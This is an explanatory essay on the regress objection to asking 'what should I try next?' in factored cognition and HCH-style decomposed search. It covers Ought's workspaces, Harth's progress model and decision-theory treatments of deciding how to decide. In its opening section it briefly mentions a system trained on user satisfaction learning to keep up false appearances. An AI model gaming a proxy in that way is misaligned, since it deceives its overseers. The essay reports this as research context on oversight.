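# The regress objection to asking "what should I try next?" when a search is split into subquestions

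## What is decomposed search, and where does "what should I try next?" come in?

Decomposed search means looking for the solution to a problem by splitting the work into subquestions. Separate workers, who can be people or AI models, answer the subquestions, and each sees only a small part of the whole. A node is one worker who has one question and a limited time to answer it, and who can ask other nodes subquestions.

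Researchers in AI safety took up this way of working because some tasks lack the signal that training needs to separate good answers from bad ones. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by where that signal can come from. In Go it comes from the rules, and in labelling photographs it comes from a person. Neither source works for tasks they called "beyond human scale", such as designing a city's transit system, because no one person can do the job or take in enough of it to judge someone else's work. Trainers could wait to see how the transit system turns out, but then each new data point would take ten years. They could also train on a quick stand-in measure, but a system that maximises reported user satisfaction, for example, may learn to keep up false appearances.

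If people could split such a task into pieces small enough for one person to do and check, the combined answer might serve as the missing signal. But somebody has to know how to split the task. When nobody does, the natural move is to ask the system itself "what should I try next?" According to the regress objection, this only postpones the problem of how to split the task.

### Factored cognition

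Ought, a non-profit that studied how machine learning could support deliberation, called the idea factored cognition. Its paper *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person with 15 minutes and a computer can look up facts, do sums and weigh considerations, but cannot learn enough of an unfamiliar branch of physics to answer a question about it. Suppose this person can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who are just as able and also have 15 minutes each, but who run so fast that their answers come back at once. Suppose also that each copy can delegate to 100 copies of its own. Two rounds of delegation provide 10,100 helpers and about 2,500 hours of thought, although no helper works for more than 15 minutes. It is an open empirical question what such a tree of helpers could and could not do.

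In Ought's version, each node works in a "workspace", a page that holds its question. The node can reply, write notes, or ask a subquestion, which opens a new workspace for another node. Only questions and answers pass between workspaces. To pass a large object, such as a book, a node sends a pointer, which is a label that another node can open if it needs to see the object. A node can therefore decide how to split a question about a book without reading it.

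In a May 2018 talk, Ought gave a safety argument for these restrictions that goes beyond the missing training signal. Developers usually train a system on its results, but two systems with the same results may be trying to do different things. Whether a system is trying to help depends on how it makes decisions, which the trainer doesn't observe. If people instead write out their reasoning in small steps, and a model learns those steps, then any bad outcome must come from a series of steps that people endorsed. The short time limit matters because it gives no node enough time to develop a long line of thought without writing it down.

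Ought called this a good starting point but far from a guarantee, which seems right. A series of steps can go wrong even when each one looks sensible to the person taking it, and in a large tree nobody sees all the steps.

### HCH and its strong form

Paul Christiano, lead author on the 2018 paper and a board member of Ought, had already described the idealised limit of such a tree in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a January 2016 post cited here as paulfchristiano (2018). He imagined a person called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine, so Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", a deliberately circular name.

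HCH is useful only if the questions get easier as they are passed down. One commenter on the post observed that if Hugh passes each question on unchanged, the result is an infinite tower in which nobody does any work. The tree can finish if he answers the easy questions and divides the hard ones.

Opinions differ widely on how much such a tree could achieve. Another commenter proposed a finite tree with ten layers, ten queries per person and one day of thought each, or a little over a billion working days in total. Christiano guessed that it could start without calculus and get roughly as far as general relativity, provided the nodes could pass pointers. He said it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus.

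In plain HCH, a helper answers one question and the asker can't contact it again. Strong HCH lets the asker keep a pointer to the helper and send follow-up messages. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* illustrates this with a node that asks a helper for the size of a football field, learns that an American one covers 4,351 square metres, and then asks the same helper "What about a soccer field?" The second question makes sense only to somebody who knows the first. Follow-ups are useful in a search because a node can go back to the helper who suggested an approach and report that it failed. Nobody can save a real person's state of mind and restart it later, so Ought gives the follow-up to a different worker, who reads the record of the earlier exchange.

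### Budgets and iterated amplification

HCH is infinite, so any system people build needs a limit. Ought's taxonomy sets one by giving each workspace a budget, which is a number of calls to the human worker. A node that asks a subquestion states how much of its own budget the helper may use. The helper reports how much it used, and that amount comes off the node's budget. Suppose a node has 50 calls left and allots 20 to a subquestion. If the helper uses 12, the node has 38 left for everything else. Splitting a question therefore means deciding both what to ask and how many calls to allot to each subquestion.

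Even with budgets, trees grow quickly. In the simplest case, each round of consultation doubles the tree, so n rounds need about 2ⁿ workers. Iterated amplification is Christiano's proposal for getting the benefit of a huge tree without running it. In the amplification step, a person works with several copies of a model to answer questions. In the distillation step, the model trains on those answers until it can give them directly, without the tree. Copies of the improved model then serve as the workers in the next tree, which can answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

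The 2018 paper implemented this with a decomposer, called H, which receives a question, picks a subquestion that would help and gets an answer from the current model, X. After a fixed number of these exchanges, H answers the original question. A second model learns to imitate H's choices, so H doesn't have to take part in every round, and X learns to predict the answers that this imitator reaches with X's help. At the start, X answers at random and can't help, so it learns only what H can answer alone. Once X has learned those answers, H can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns these answers next.

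Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network and tracking where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. X learned all five almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. Depending on the problem, it needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved questions.

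But these results offer little evidence about how to choose what to ask, because H was a hand-written program with the right way of splitting each problem built in. The paper states that the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks. It mentions the harder case only in passing, remarking that once X is very sophisticated, H might delegate even the job of finding a useful subquestion.

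Ought finished its experiments on evaluating arguments in pieces at the end of 2019. It built Elicit, an AI tool for reasoning that became a separate company, and most of Ought's staff moved to it (Ought, 2023). Trees of helpers have since returned in AI agents. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained agents to delegate subtasks to new copies of themselves, up to ten layers deep. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) still list iterated amplification among the proposed ways of extending human oversight.

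### A problem that comes with its own split

Two examples from Ought's taxonomy show where the problem arises. In the first, a node receives the question "What is 351 * 5019?" It asks one helper for 300 × 5019 and gets 1,505,700, and asks another for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950. It needs no helper for the remaining 1 × 5019. The node then asks for the sum of the three numbers, gets 1,761,669, and returns that as its answer.

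The rules of arithmetic fix which subquestions to ask in this tree, so no helper has to work out what to do next. The rules also guarantee that the subanswers combine into the full answer, and they make each subquestion easier than the original question. A helper who finds 300 × 5019 too hard can ask for 3 × 5019 and append two zeros. With pointers to handle very long numbers, the same routine would work for factors of any length.

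Ought pointed out that a tree of nodes with pointers can carry out any algorithm, not just arithmetic, because each node can perform one step of the program and pass on the rest. So if such a tree fails on a problem despite enough budget and careful workers, it has failed to find the right program, which here means the right sequence of subquestions. In this system, the work of finding that sequence is also split among nodes with 15 minutes each.

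### A problem that doesn't

The second example begins with the question "How many US dimes would it take to fill a bathtub?" The node first asks for the volume of a dime and learns that it is 0.34 cubic centimetres. Then it asks, "What are a few different ways we could approach the task". A helper returns a list of five approaches. The node has other helpers apply each approach to the bathtub and gets back five results.

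One approach might be to divide the volume of the tub by the volume of a dime and allow for the gaps between coins. Another might be to count the dimes that fit in a jar and multiply by the number of jars that fill the tub. Each approach gives its own estimate of the whole number, whereas the pieces of the multiplication were added together to get one answer. If the five results disagree, the node still has to choose between them. It has also used five attempts where a well-informed person would have needed one.

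The question about the dime's volume is an object-level question, which is about the problem itself, while the question about approaches is a meta-question, which is about how to work on the problem. "What should I try next?" is the most general form of meta-question. By asking for the dime's volume first, the node had already leaned towards an estimate by volume before anybody had listed the alternatives. A node always chooses some approach, whether it asks which one to use or simply starts.

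Most adults could estimate the dimes without asking for a list of approaches. Ought's case for meta-questions rests on harder problems, such as an exercise from halfway through a mathematics textbook. Readers who have worked through the earlier chapters have a feel for what to try, which a node with 15 minutes and no such background lacks. Ought acknowledged in the talk that it wasn't clear how to replace that feel with explicit questions, but thought it was necessary. If a tree is to compete with other systematic ways of solving problems, its users can't rely on seeing a good split directly and will have to use the system to find one.

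### Levels

In the procedure Ought suggested, a node first asks "What approach should we take to problem #1?" and then asks for the result of carrying out the approach it receives. A node can also apply this procedure to the first question, by asking how to find an approach. Ought called this going "meta twice".

A question's level is the number of steps it stands above the problem:

| Level | General form | In the bathtub case |
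|---|---|---|
| 0 | The problem, and subquestions about it | What is the volume of a dime? |
| 1 | What should I try next? | What are a few ways to approach this estimate? |
| 2 | How should I decide what to try? | Should we look for approaches by recalling similar estimates, or by listing what we can measure? |

A question's level is different from its depth in the tree. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers may need a tree many layers deep, but every question in it is at level 0. The bathtub node reached level 1 with its second question. Some designs use level-1 questions constantly. In meta-execution, another of Christiano's schemes, every step begins with a meta-question about what action to take.

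Ought expected higher-level questions to help. A larger budget for the level-1 question could radically change the approach to the problem, and a larger budget at level 2 could likewise improve how the system looks for approaches. But the calls for all of these questions come out of the budget for the original problem, so every call a node uses to choose an approach is one it can't use to carry it out.

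## What does the regress objection claim?

A meta-question is worth its cost only if the answer improves the search. According to the regress objection it won't, because a node that doesn't know what to try is no better placed to work out how to find something to try. The argument runs as follows:

1. To work on a problem, a node has to choose a next step, such as a subquestion or an approach.
2. When nobody knows how to split the problem, the node can't see which steps are good, so it has to ask "what should I try next?"
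3. That question is another open-ended search. It has many possible answers, and no rule picks out the good ones.
4. Premises 1 and 2 hold for every open-ended search, including the search for an answer to a meta-question.
5. Therefore the node has to ask "how should I decide what to try?" before it can answer "what should I try next?", and it needs yet another question before it can answer that one, and so on up the levels.

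Premise 1 is hard to deny. Premise 3 fails for multiplication, but the objection only concerns problems that don't already specify how to split them. Premise 2 is more doubtful, because a node that can't identify a good step could follow a fixed rule or a hunch instead of asking. Premise 4 is also doubtful, because "How should I decide what to try?" might have only a few sensible answers even when the problem has thousands of possible approaches.

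People who accept the conclusion can interpret it in quite different ways, and a reply to one interpretation may not answer the others.

### Three versions

In version (a), the chain of questions never ends. The node with the bathtub can't estimate anything until it has an approach, and can't pick an approach until it knows how to look for one, so it never gets to the bathtub. A budget does end the chain, but a node that spends one of its 50 calls on each level runs out after 50 levels and still has no estimate. To answer version (a), a critic has to find a question that a node can answer without asking another. Rafael Harth, whose own objection comes below, thought every node contains such a step, because nobody can split a person's final act of judging the answers they have received.

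In version (b), the chain ends, but nothing justifies where it stops. Suppose the node goes up to level 2 and decides to look for approaches by recalling similar estimates, because that came to mind first. Everything it does afterwards depends on a choice that nobody examined. The choice may be good, but the node has no grounds for expecting it to be, and Ought's safety argument relied on people endorsing each step. A resource limit answers version (a) but not version (b), which requires either a reason to trust the last choice or a reason to think that little depends on it.

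In version (c), the chain ends, perhaps after a single meta-question, but each meta-question is as hard as the problem, so asking it gains nothing. Someone at the first junction of a maze might ask "left or right?" Without a map, they can only be sure of the answer by finding a route to the exit, which solves the maze. This isn't strictly a regress, because one level is enough to cause the trouble. This version has the most practical force, because a node could have an excellent rule for when to stop asking and still waste every call it used on meta-questions. To answer it, a critic has to show that choosing an approach often takes less work than completing the search.

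### The alternating problem

Harth, a writer on the forum LessWrong, gave the clearest statement of version (c) in *FC final: Can Factored Cognition schemes scale?* (2021), the last post in a series on factored cognition. He started from how one person thinks. When he multiplied two small numbers in his head, his mind first produced an easier calculation, then another, and then the addition that joined them. He thought people choose a Christmas present in much the same way. They ask what would make a friend happy, then what her hobbies are, and after some thought they may ask what kind of present she couldn't choose better for herself. Nobody writes out this list in advance, because the later questions depend on the answers to the earlier ones.

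If ordinary thought already works by splitting problems, splitting can't be what sets HCH apart. Harth compared a person with one hour at the top of an HCH tree to a person who thinks alone for a hundred years. Both split the problem, and both can choose each question based on everything before it. But the solitary thinker can switch between asking and answering millions of times, while the person in the tree can switch only as often as an hour allows, a limit Harth called the alternating problem. The person in the tree does get a full answer to any question that isn't too hard, whereas the solitary thinker may make only a little progress on each.

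The limit matters because good questions tend to come from earlier answers. In one of Harth's examples, a chess player studies several lines of play and notices that in most of them her opponent's bishop can trap her queen. She asks how to deal with the bishop only after noticing this. If she had instead begun by asking a helper "what should I ask about this position?", the helper would have had to study the same lines to suggest asking about the bishop.

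Harth concluded that finding the perfect questions should be roughly as hard as solving the problem. The helper in an HCH tree is a copy of the asker with the same one-hour limit. So if a problem needs more rounds of asking and answering than one node has time for, and "what should I try next?" needs about as many, the helper will fail too.

Harth supported this claim with examples and introspection but did not prove it. He also wrote about perfect questions, whereas a node only needs a question good enough to help, which may be much easier to find.

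A reader of an earlier post in the series pointed out that an infinite HCH tree could avoid the regress by searching through all possible ways of splitting a problem. Harth agreed but excluded brute force because no real system could imitate it. With just ten candidate questions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences to try.

### A model of progress

Harth built a simple model of the alternating problem. Each question has a difficulty, and a node solves it once the node's progress, measured on the same scale, reaches that difficulty. The model needs a rule for how much progress one answer adds.

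One possible rule is that each answer covers a fixed share of the difficulty. If the share were a tenth, ten questions would solve any problem. Harth rejected this rule by comparing three problems. The first is the opening exercise of a textbook, which asks for the reciprocal of a complex number. A reader who asks how to make the denominator real is almost finished. The second, from chapter 9 of the same book, asks for a proof about "nilpotent" operators, and learning what the word means is only a small step towards the proof. The third asks whether every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and the answer to any ordinary subquestion brings a node barely any closer to a solution.

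The third problem is Goldbach's conjecture. Harth's footnote mistakenly calls it the twin prime conjecture, a separate claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. His sample subquestion, about the gaps between primes, also fits twin primes better. The mistake doesn't affect his argument, since he only needed a problem on which one answer barely helps, and Goldbach's conjecture is still open. A post on the blog Explaining Science (2019, updated November 2026) describes it as neither proved nor disproved. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, still treated it as unproved on 4 December, with checks up to 4 × 10¹⁸.

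Harth preferred a second rule, in which each answer adds a fixed share, c, of the progress the node has already made. This fits the chess example, where the player could use an answer about the bishop only because she had studied the position. If f(t) is progress after t questions, then

f(t) = f(t − 1) + c × f(t − 1) = (1 + c) × f(t − 1).

Each question multiplies progress by 1 + c. A node that starts with progress of 1 therefore has

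f(t) = (1 + c)ᵗ.

Suppose a node can ask 20 questions and each answer adds a tenth, so c = 0.1. It ends with 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. Harth supposed that the solitary thinker, who spends only a few seconds on each question, gains a thousandth as much from each, so c = 0.0001. After 20 questions the thinker has only about 1.002. But the thinker matches the node after about 19,000 questions, which at five seconds each take a little over a day of non-stop thought, and reaches about 10⁴³ after a million.

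Adding more layers of helpers doesn't help the top node, because Harth already assumed that the helpers' answers were perfect, and the top node can still ask only twenty questions. Nodes can answer everything up to some level of difficulty, because their helpers can reliably answer slightly easier questions. Above that level, a single node runs out of time before it understands the problem well enough, however good the answers it receives.

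### How far to trust the model

The gap between 6.7 and 10⁴³ comes from the model's assumptions, some of which are doubtful. Harth himself said that progress on real problems is very uneven and that the model is only an approximation.

The first assumption is that a single number can measure progress. Goldbach's conjecture shows how hard it would be to assign that number. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker relative of the conjecture, according to the Chinese news report *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (凤凰网, 2026). It proved that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 20 = 8 + 12, where 8 is 2 × 2 × 2 and 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, although neither is prime. A mathematician had earlier proved this only for sufficiently large even numbers, and only by assuming another famous conjecture. The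 news report suggests that the new result may be the key to proving the original conjecture. But the eventual proof may not use it, and until there is a proof, nobody can say how much progress the result represents.

A single number also can't represent the value of a dead end. Ruling out an approach is useful, but the node that does so may be no nearer to a solution by any measure it could apply at the time.

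The second assumption is that c stays constant, and the result depends heavily on it. Suppose the easy gains come first, so that the node's first answer adds a tenth, its second a twentieth, its third a thirtieth, and so on. Twenty questions then take the node to 1.42. If the solitary thinker's gains start at a thousandth of the node's and shrink in the same way, a million questions take the thinker only to 1.0014, and the thinker won't catch up in a hundred years. Harth gave good reasons to think that understanding improves later questions, but not that it improves them at a steady rate forever.

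An answer from the tree may also be worth more than a thousand times as much as a few seconds of thought. Elsewhere in the post, Harth imagined a node that receives the result of 1,000 hours of work by its helpers, which is 720,000 times as long as five seconds. If an answer's value were proportional to the time spent on it, a million questions would take the solitary thinker only to 1.15. With c constant, the thinker would still overtake the node, but after about two years instead of a day.

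The assumption of perfect answers, by contrast, favours HCH, so dropping it would strengthen Harth's case. If each of a node's 20 answers had a 95% chance of being right, all 20 would be right only about 36% of the time. Real nodes could check some answers by asking again, but each check would use up one of their few questions.

The objection supports a narrower claim than the figures suggest. If later questions depend on earlier answers, a limit on the number of rounds is a serious handicap, and a bigger tree doesn't remove it. But we can't use the model to estimate how serious the handicap is on a particular problem, because nobody has measured c or shown that it is constant.

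### The translation problem

The solitary thinker also has the advantage of never having to explain anything. Nodes can share only what they write down, so a node whose helpers have worked for 1,000 hours gets their report but not their understanding. When the node asks for help, it can likewise pass on only the background knowledge it writes down. Harth called this the translation problem.

Reading a summary can't give a node a skill that takes many examples to learn, such as the feel for what to try that a reader gets from a textbook. A helper answering a narrow question may also leave out a finding that is more important to the whole problem than the answer it was asked for, because it doesn't realise that the finding matters. Harth thought that one of the main ideas in his own series had begun as a footnote.

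The effect that matters most to the regress objection is on meta-questions that a node asks partway through a search. At the start, "what is the best way to think about this?" needs little explanation. Later, the node has to ask what the best way is given everything it has found so far, and write all of that out. Suppose a node has an hour, each subquestion yields one finding, and each finding takes 15 seconds to write down. If the node asks a meta-question before each of its 20 subquestions and repeats all its findings each time, it will write down 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 19 = 190 findings. That takes 47.5 minutes and leaves 12.5 minutes for everything else.

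A node could save most of this time by keeping notes and sending a pointer to them, although the helper would then have to spend some of its own time reading them. Strong HCH also helps, because it allows follow-up messages. Harth accepted that these would deal with missing context but thought his other difficulties would remain. That seems a little ungenerous, since missing context is what makes late meta-questions take so much time. But follow-ups don't give the top node more time or teach anyone a new skill.

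### Getting stuck

Harth's last argument comes from his experience of sometimes getting stuck on difficult problems. He argued that this shouldn't happen if people could always find the next useful subquestion with limited effort, because they could then answer it, or split it again if it was too hard. When he is stuck, he wants a new way to approach the problem rather than the answer to a subquestion he already has. He inferred that working out how to split a problem is a large part of the work, and speculated that it may be most of it.

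This familiar experience shows that people can't always come up with useful subquestions when they need them, but it is evidence about one person thinking alone. People who are stuck often ask a colleague how they would approach the problem, and sometimes the colleague knows because they have seen something similar. HCH provides a copy of the same person, who is less likely to know.

Getting stuck is also hard to reconcile with Harth's model. If every answer multiplied progress by the same factor, people would speed up the longer they worked and never feel that they had stopped. He could reply that the model describes a long-run average. But the more often people are stuck, the less plausible a constant c becomes, and the solitary thinker's huge lead depends on c being constant.

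### Harth's prediction

Harth tentatively concluded that an HCH tree would not be superintelligent, though he was more hopeful about debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue before a human judge. He gave an 85% chance that Ought would fail to demonstrate something roughly equivalent to solving the hardest exercise in a textbook with a structure like strong HCH. Each participant would have at most 30 minutes and no familiarity with the material. Before writing the series, he would have put that chance at 50 to 60%. He had no inside knowledge, and he was doubtful partly because such a test might be hard to set up even if the method could work.

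There is no sign that Ought ever attempted the demonstration, and its experiments on evaluating arguments in pieces had ended before Harth made the forecast. The forecast has held as he worded it, but this isn't evidence that choosing subquestions is as hard as solving the problem, because apparently nobody ran the experiment. Even a failed attempt might not have settled the matter. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought iterated amplification could still work even though he didn't expect a small number of people to solve hard textbook exercises this way without additional tricks.

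## Must the chain of questions go on for ever?

People have worried for years that HCH is open to version (a) of the objection, in which the chain never ends. In a comment on paulfchristiano's post defining HCH, Richard Kennaway asked how the recursion "bottoms out". The machine imitates Hugh perfectly, so if Hugh answers a question by asking the machine, the imitated Hugh must do the same, and so must the next one. If Hugh answers without the machine, nobody uses it. And if the chain did stop at, say, the tenth Hugh, Kennaway asked what made him behave differently from the ninth, and whether he knew he was the tenth.

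Another commenter, Vaniver, replied with an example. Hugh can't prove a conjecture, but sees that he could if he had three lemmas (smaller results used as steps in a proof). He asks the machine for each lemma. The copy who receives the first lemma is stuck too, and splits it into three lemmas of his own. The copy who receives the first of those proves it and sends back the proof. All the copies follow the same rule, and the last one behaves differently only because his question is easier. He doesn't need to know how far down the tree he is. A copy who can neither answer nor split his question can report that he made no progress, which also ends the branch.

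Kennaway then stated the condition more exactly. Hugh must ask the machine only questions that are "smaller" than his own, by some measure that can't keep falling for ever, such as the number of digits. A node that has to multiply by a four-digit number can ask about three-digit numbers, and its helper can ask about two-digit numbers, but the chain must stop at one digit.

Without such a condition, HCH may not be well defined. If Hugh passes every question on to the machine and repeats its answer, any answer fits the definition. Christiano accepted that many machines could satisfy the definition in cases like this. He thought that anyone worried about a bad one would have to rule it out.

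Meta-questions have no obvious size. "How should I decide what to try?" looks no smaller than "what should I try next?" and, if anything, larger. If the search has a limited budget of calls, the number left can serve as the measure of size instead, since it falls with every question.

### A step that nobody can split

Even without a budget, the chain ends when Hugh uses his helpers' answers to solve his own problem in his head, a step that Harth thought nobody could split. Debate has a similar step. The AI systems argue about smaller and smaller parts of a claim until they reach a statement they can't usefully divide, and the human judge has to decide whether it is true. Harth thought people overlook this step when they picture splitting as endless, especially once the job of splitting a problem is itself split. He added that in the idealised versions of both schemes, mistakes can enter only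 at this step.

His point leads to a short argument against version (a). Suppose no node could take a step without first asking which step to take. Asking a question is also a step, so a node couldn't ask "what should I try next?" until it had asked whether to ask that, and it would never ask anything. But the bathtub node asked for a list of approaches without first asking whether it should. So premise 2 of the objection, that a node has to ask when it can't see which steps are good, is false as a general claim.

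This relies heavily on Hugh's private thinking. If he chooses his first question without writing down why, nobody else can check the choice, and he may not be able to defend it himself. So answering version (a) does not answer version (b), in which the chain stops at a choice that nothing justifies.

### Two searches that guide each other

Some searches can also avoid adding level upon level by alternating between two kinds of search, each of which guides the other. In a LessWrong discussion of optimisation problems with very many dimensions, one participant argued that people must originally have used trial and error to find any rule for guiding a search, so planning only moves the guesswork up a level. Another participant agreed that this would be true if there were just one extra level, but replied that a searcher can alternate in this way.

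In mathematics, the two searches are for proofs and for counterexamples. Suppose somebody wants to prove that the product of any three consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 6. One strategy is to show that one of the three numbers must be divisible by 6. A search for counterexamples soon turns up 2, 3 and 4, whose product, 24, is divisible by 6 although none of the three numbers is. This rules out the strategy and suggests a better one, since the factors 2 and 3 come from different numbers.

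The search for a proof can then guide the search for counterexamples. One of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3, so the theorem holds whenever the product is even. Any counterexample would therefore need an odd product, so all three numbers would have to be odd. That is impossible because every second number is even, which completes the proof. The searcher never had to ask how to decide how to look for a strategy.

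A maze works in the same way. A path cannot cross an unbroken line of wall, so someone looking for a path can use the stretches of wall they have found to rule out routes. Someone looking for an unbroken wall can likewise use the stretches of open path they have found.

This is a good reply to version (a), because it describes an open-ended search that gets guidance without going up a level each time. It also helps with version (b), because a searcher who drops a strategy because of a counterexample has a reason that anybody can check.

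But alternating between the two searches doesn't settle every choice. Somebody had to think of the first strategy, and somebody has to decide when to switch. The participant who proposed the alternation allowed that a searcher might use some random search before switching. Both searches can also stall, as they have for Goldbach's conjecture. Many problems have no obvious second search. It isn't clear, for example, what would count as a counterexample to "estimate the dimes by volume", or to an idea for a Christmas present.

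### Deciding how to decide

Decision theorists were working on version (b) long before anybody proposed HCH. In 1967, the statistician Leonard Savage considered a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Standard theory requires people to act on everything that follows from what they know. The digit follows from the definition of π, so the person would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without leading to paradox. The natural repair is to have the person weigh that cost against the benefit, but the weighing takes thought too.

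Lin's *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) describes the regress as a problem about justification. Whenever people make a decision, they could have looked for more alternatives or used a different rule, so how to decide is itself a decision, and so on. In daily life everybody stops at some point, and the problem is to explain what makes stopping there rational.

In Lin's solution, deliberation has to stop after a finite number of steps, and a person is justified in stopping when further deliberation about how to decide no longer looks clearly better than taking one of the available acts. Suppose the bathtub node has 20 calls left and could either start estimating by volume or use five calls to decide how to choose an approach. If using the five calls that way doesn't look clearly better, the node may start estimating.

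This puts the burden of proof on continuing, which is enough to justify a stop but doesn't guarantee a good result. A node with very little information will rarely have evidence of a clear advantage in asking another question, so it may stop immediately even when one more question would have helped a great deal.

Lin connected his solution with adaptive rationality, the view that a simple way of deciding can be rational because it suits the environment where people use it. If a node's habits suit the problems it receives, we have some reason to expect good results from stopping when the node stops. But if a problem is unfamiliar, perhaps nobody knows whether those habits suit it.

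Lin also noted a parallel with beliefs. Some philosophers think a belief can rest on an infinite chain of reasons, provided nobody has to go through them all. Others think the chain ends in beliefs that need no further support, or that beliefs support one another as a set. The first view resembles an economist's earlier treatment of the regress of decisions.

### Lipman's infinite regress

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, started from an inconsistency in how economists often explained imperfect choices. They assumed that finding the best action would take people too much effort, but that people could still find the best way of deciding, given the effort involved.

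In one of his examples, an agent can either take $100 or accept a gamble. The gamble pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime, and $200 if it isn't. The number is written down in front of the agent, so the payoff follows from what she knows, but she hasn't worked it out. Lipman built a model of her situation in rounds:

1. List her possible actions, which are to take the $100 or to gamble. Add what she is uncertain about, which is whether the number is prime. One of the two possibilities is logically impossible, but she doesn't know which.
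2. Add every plan for reducing that uncertainty before acting. One plan is to test the number on a computer, then take the $100 if it is prime and gamble if it isn't. Acting at once remains an option.
3. Add her uncertainty about these plans. She may not know how long the test takes, or whether her computer can run it.
4. Add every plan for reducing this further uncertainty, such as buying a book of algorithms first. Then add her uncertainty about those plans, and continue until a round adds nothing new.

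The rounds may never stop adding options. A plan could investigate one uncertainty from the first round, then one from the second, and so on without end. No finite round can contain this plan, because it uses something from a later round. So even all the finite rounds together leave out an option.

Lipman therefore continued the rounds transfinitely, that is, past all the whole numbers. The first transfinite round collects everything from rounds 1, 2, 3 and so on. The next adds the plans that were still missing, and the process continues from there.

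He then proved that the process reaches a point where nothing is missing. Write D for a set of options, S for the agent's uncertainty about them, and D(S) for all the plans she could use to reduce that uncertainty. Lipman showed that there is a stage α at which

D at stage α = D(S at stage α).

At this stage, which he called a fixed point, the model contains all her uncertainty about every option, and every way of reducing it is already an option. The proof works because each inquiry can use information from only a limited number of rounds, and each plan can generate only a limited number of possible histories of questions and answers. These limits may be infinite, but some infinities are larger than others, and Lipman chose a stage high enough that no plan within the limits can draw on rounds all the way up to it. Every plan has therefore appeared at some earlier stage.

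The limit on inquiries is necessary. With three possible states of the world, there are 2³ = 8 sets of states, and an agent might ask of each set whether it contains the true state. There are always more sets than states, even when there are infinitely many states. If the agent could ask about every set, she would always have more plans than there are states to describe her uncertainty about those plans, so there would be no fixed point.

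The last step is to assume she picks the option she sees as best. Lipman argued that this no longer requires any special ability, because the model already includes everything she believes about her options, including the options of thinking more, and it would be strange for her to see one option as best and choose another. The economist goes through the rounds to describe her situation properly, and she doesn't have to go through them herself.

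The mathematics may be simpler for a node in a decomposed search. Lipman showed that the finite rounds are enough if each inquiry has finitely many possible answers, every plan has a limited number of steps, and each inquiry uses information from a limited number of rounds. A node with 50 calls and answers of at most a page meets the first two conditions. If a node had three calls and got only yes-or-no answers, a plan could lead to at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 histories, including the one in which the node hasn't asked anything yet.

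### How good is the option that looks best?

Lipman set out to show that economists can assume, without contradiction, that people choose what they perceive to be the best way of deciding, and he succeeded. His result answers version (b) to the extent that version (b) asks for consistency, but it doesn't guarantee that the choice is a good one.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the number is prime. She then values the gamble at 0.9 × $200 = $180. A perfect test would let her take the $100 whenever the number was prime, which raises the value to 0.9 × $200 + 0.1 × $100 = $190, so the test is worth up to $10 to her. If she believes running the test would take $15 worth of effort, she gambles at once. If the number is in fact prime, she gets nothing, and the test might have taken only one click, but she still chose the option she perceived as best.

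Lipman accepted this, and wrote that perceptions may be "highly imperfect, even totally inaccurate". He took them as given and called the question of where they come from important and difficult. He also pointed out that his proof shows that a suitable model exists, but not how to build it. A node that can't work out how to split a problem needs help with exactly what he left out, because either no approach looks more promising than the others or the wrong one does.

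Even at the fixed point, no plan can remove the agent's uncertainty about that same plan. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) similarly argues that whenever an agent reasons about the cost of its reasoning, it incurs a further cost that its calculation leaves out. For example, someone might set aside ten minutes to plan an hour's work, but deciding whether ten minutes is the right amount also takes time. Agents can still use such reasoning, according to the paper, but it can't completely solve the problem of limited resources.

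Its alternative is to model an agent that doesn't know its own limits. The agent deliberates until something interrupts it, then returns the answer it has. The interruption ends the chain from outside, as Ought's budgets do. How good the answer is depends on how far the agent had got by then.

### Judging each level separately

Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, doubted that people with limited time face anything like Lipman's infinite series of decisions, because each extra level takes much more thought and soon adds little. He argued that a solution to the regress should identify the decision problem such people face, show that this problem normally has a rational answer, and explain how they could face it at all.

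He also pointed out that solutions based on infinite series can have a serious drawback. In work by the economist Philippe Mongin, a solution existed only if the agent's way of deciding led to the same action whatever the facts were, which means the agent would have to ignore all evidence.

Thorstad classed Lipman's approach under the "way of indirection", the view that an action is rational if it results from a rational way of deciding. He argued against this view with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people quickly conclude that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents.

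It may be rational to let quick answers like this stand. Suppose they are right 95% of the time, a mistake costs $1, and checking an answer takes effort worth 10 cents. Checking every answer would cost 10 cents each time and save an average of 5 cents. But the answer "10 cents" is still wrong, and the reasoning that led to it was bad. Under the way of indirection, the answer has to count as rational because the policy behind it was rational.

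The "way of weakening" lowers the standard, so that an option only has to be good enough. The social theorist Jon Elster used this idea to end the regress by proposing that, at some level, people should stop deliberating and satisfice, which means taking the first option that meets a standard they have set.

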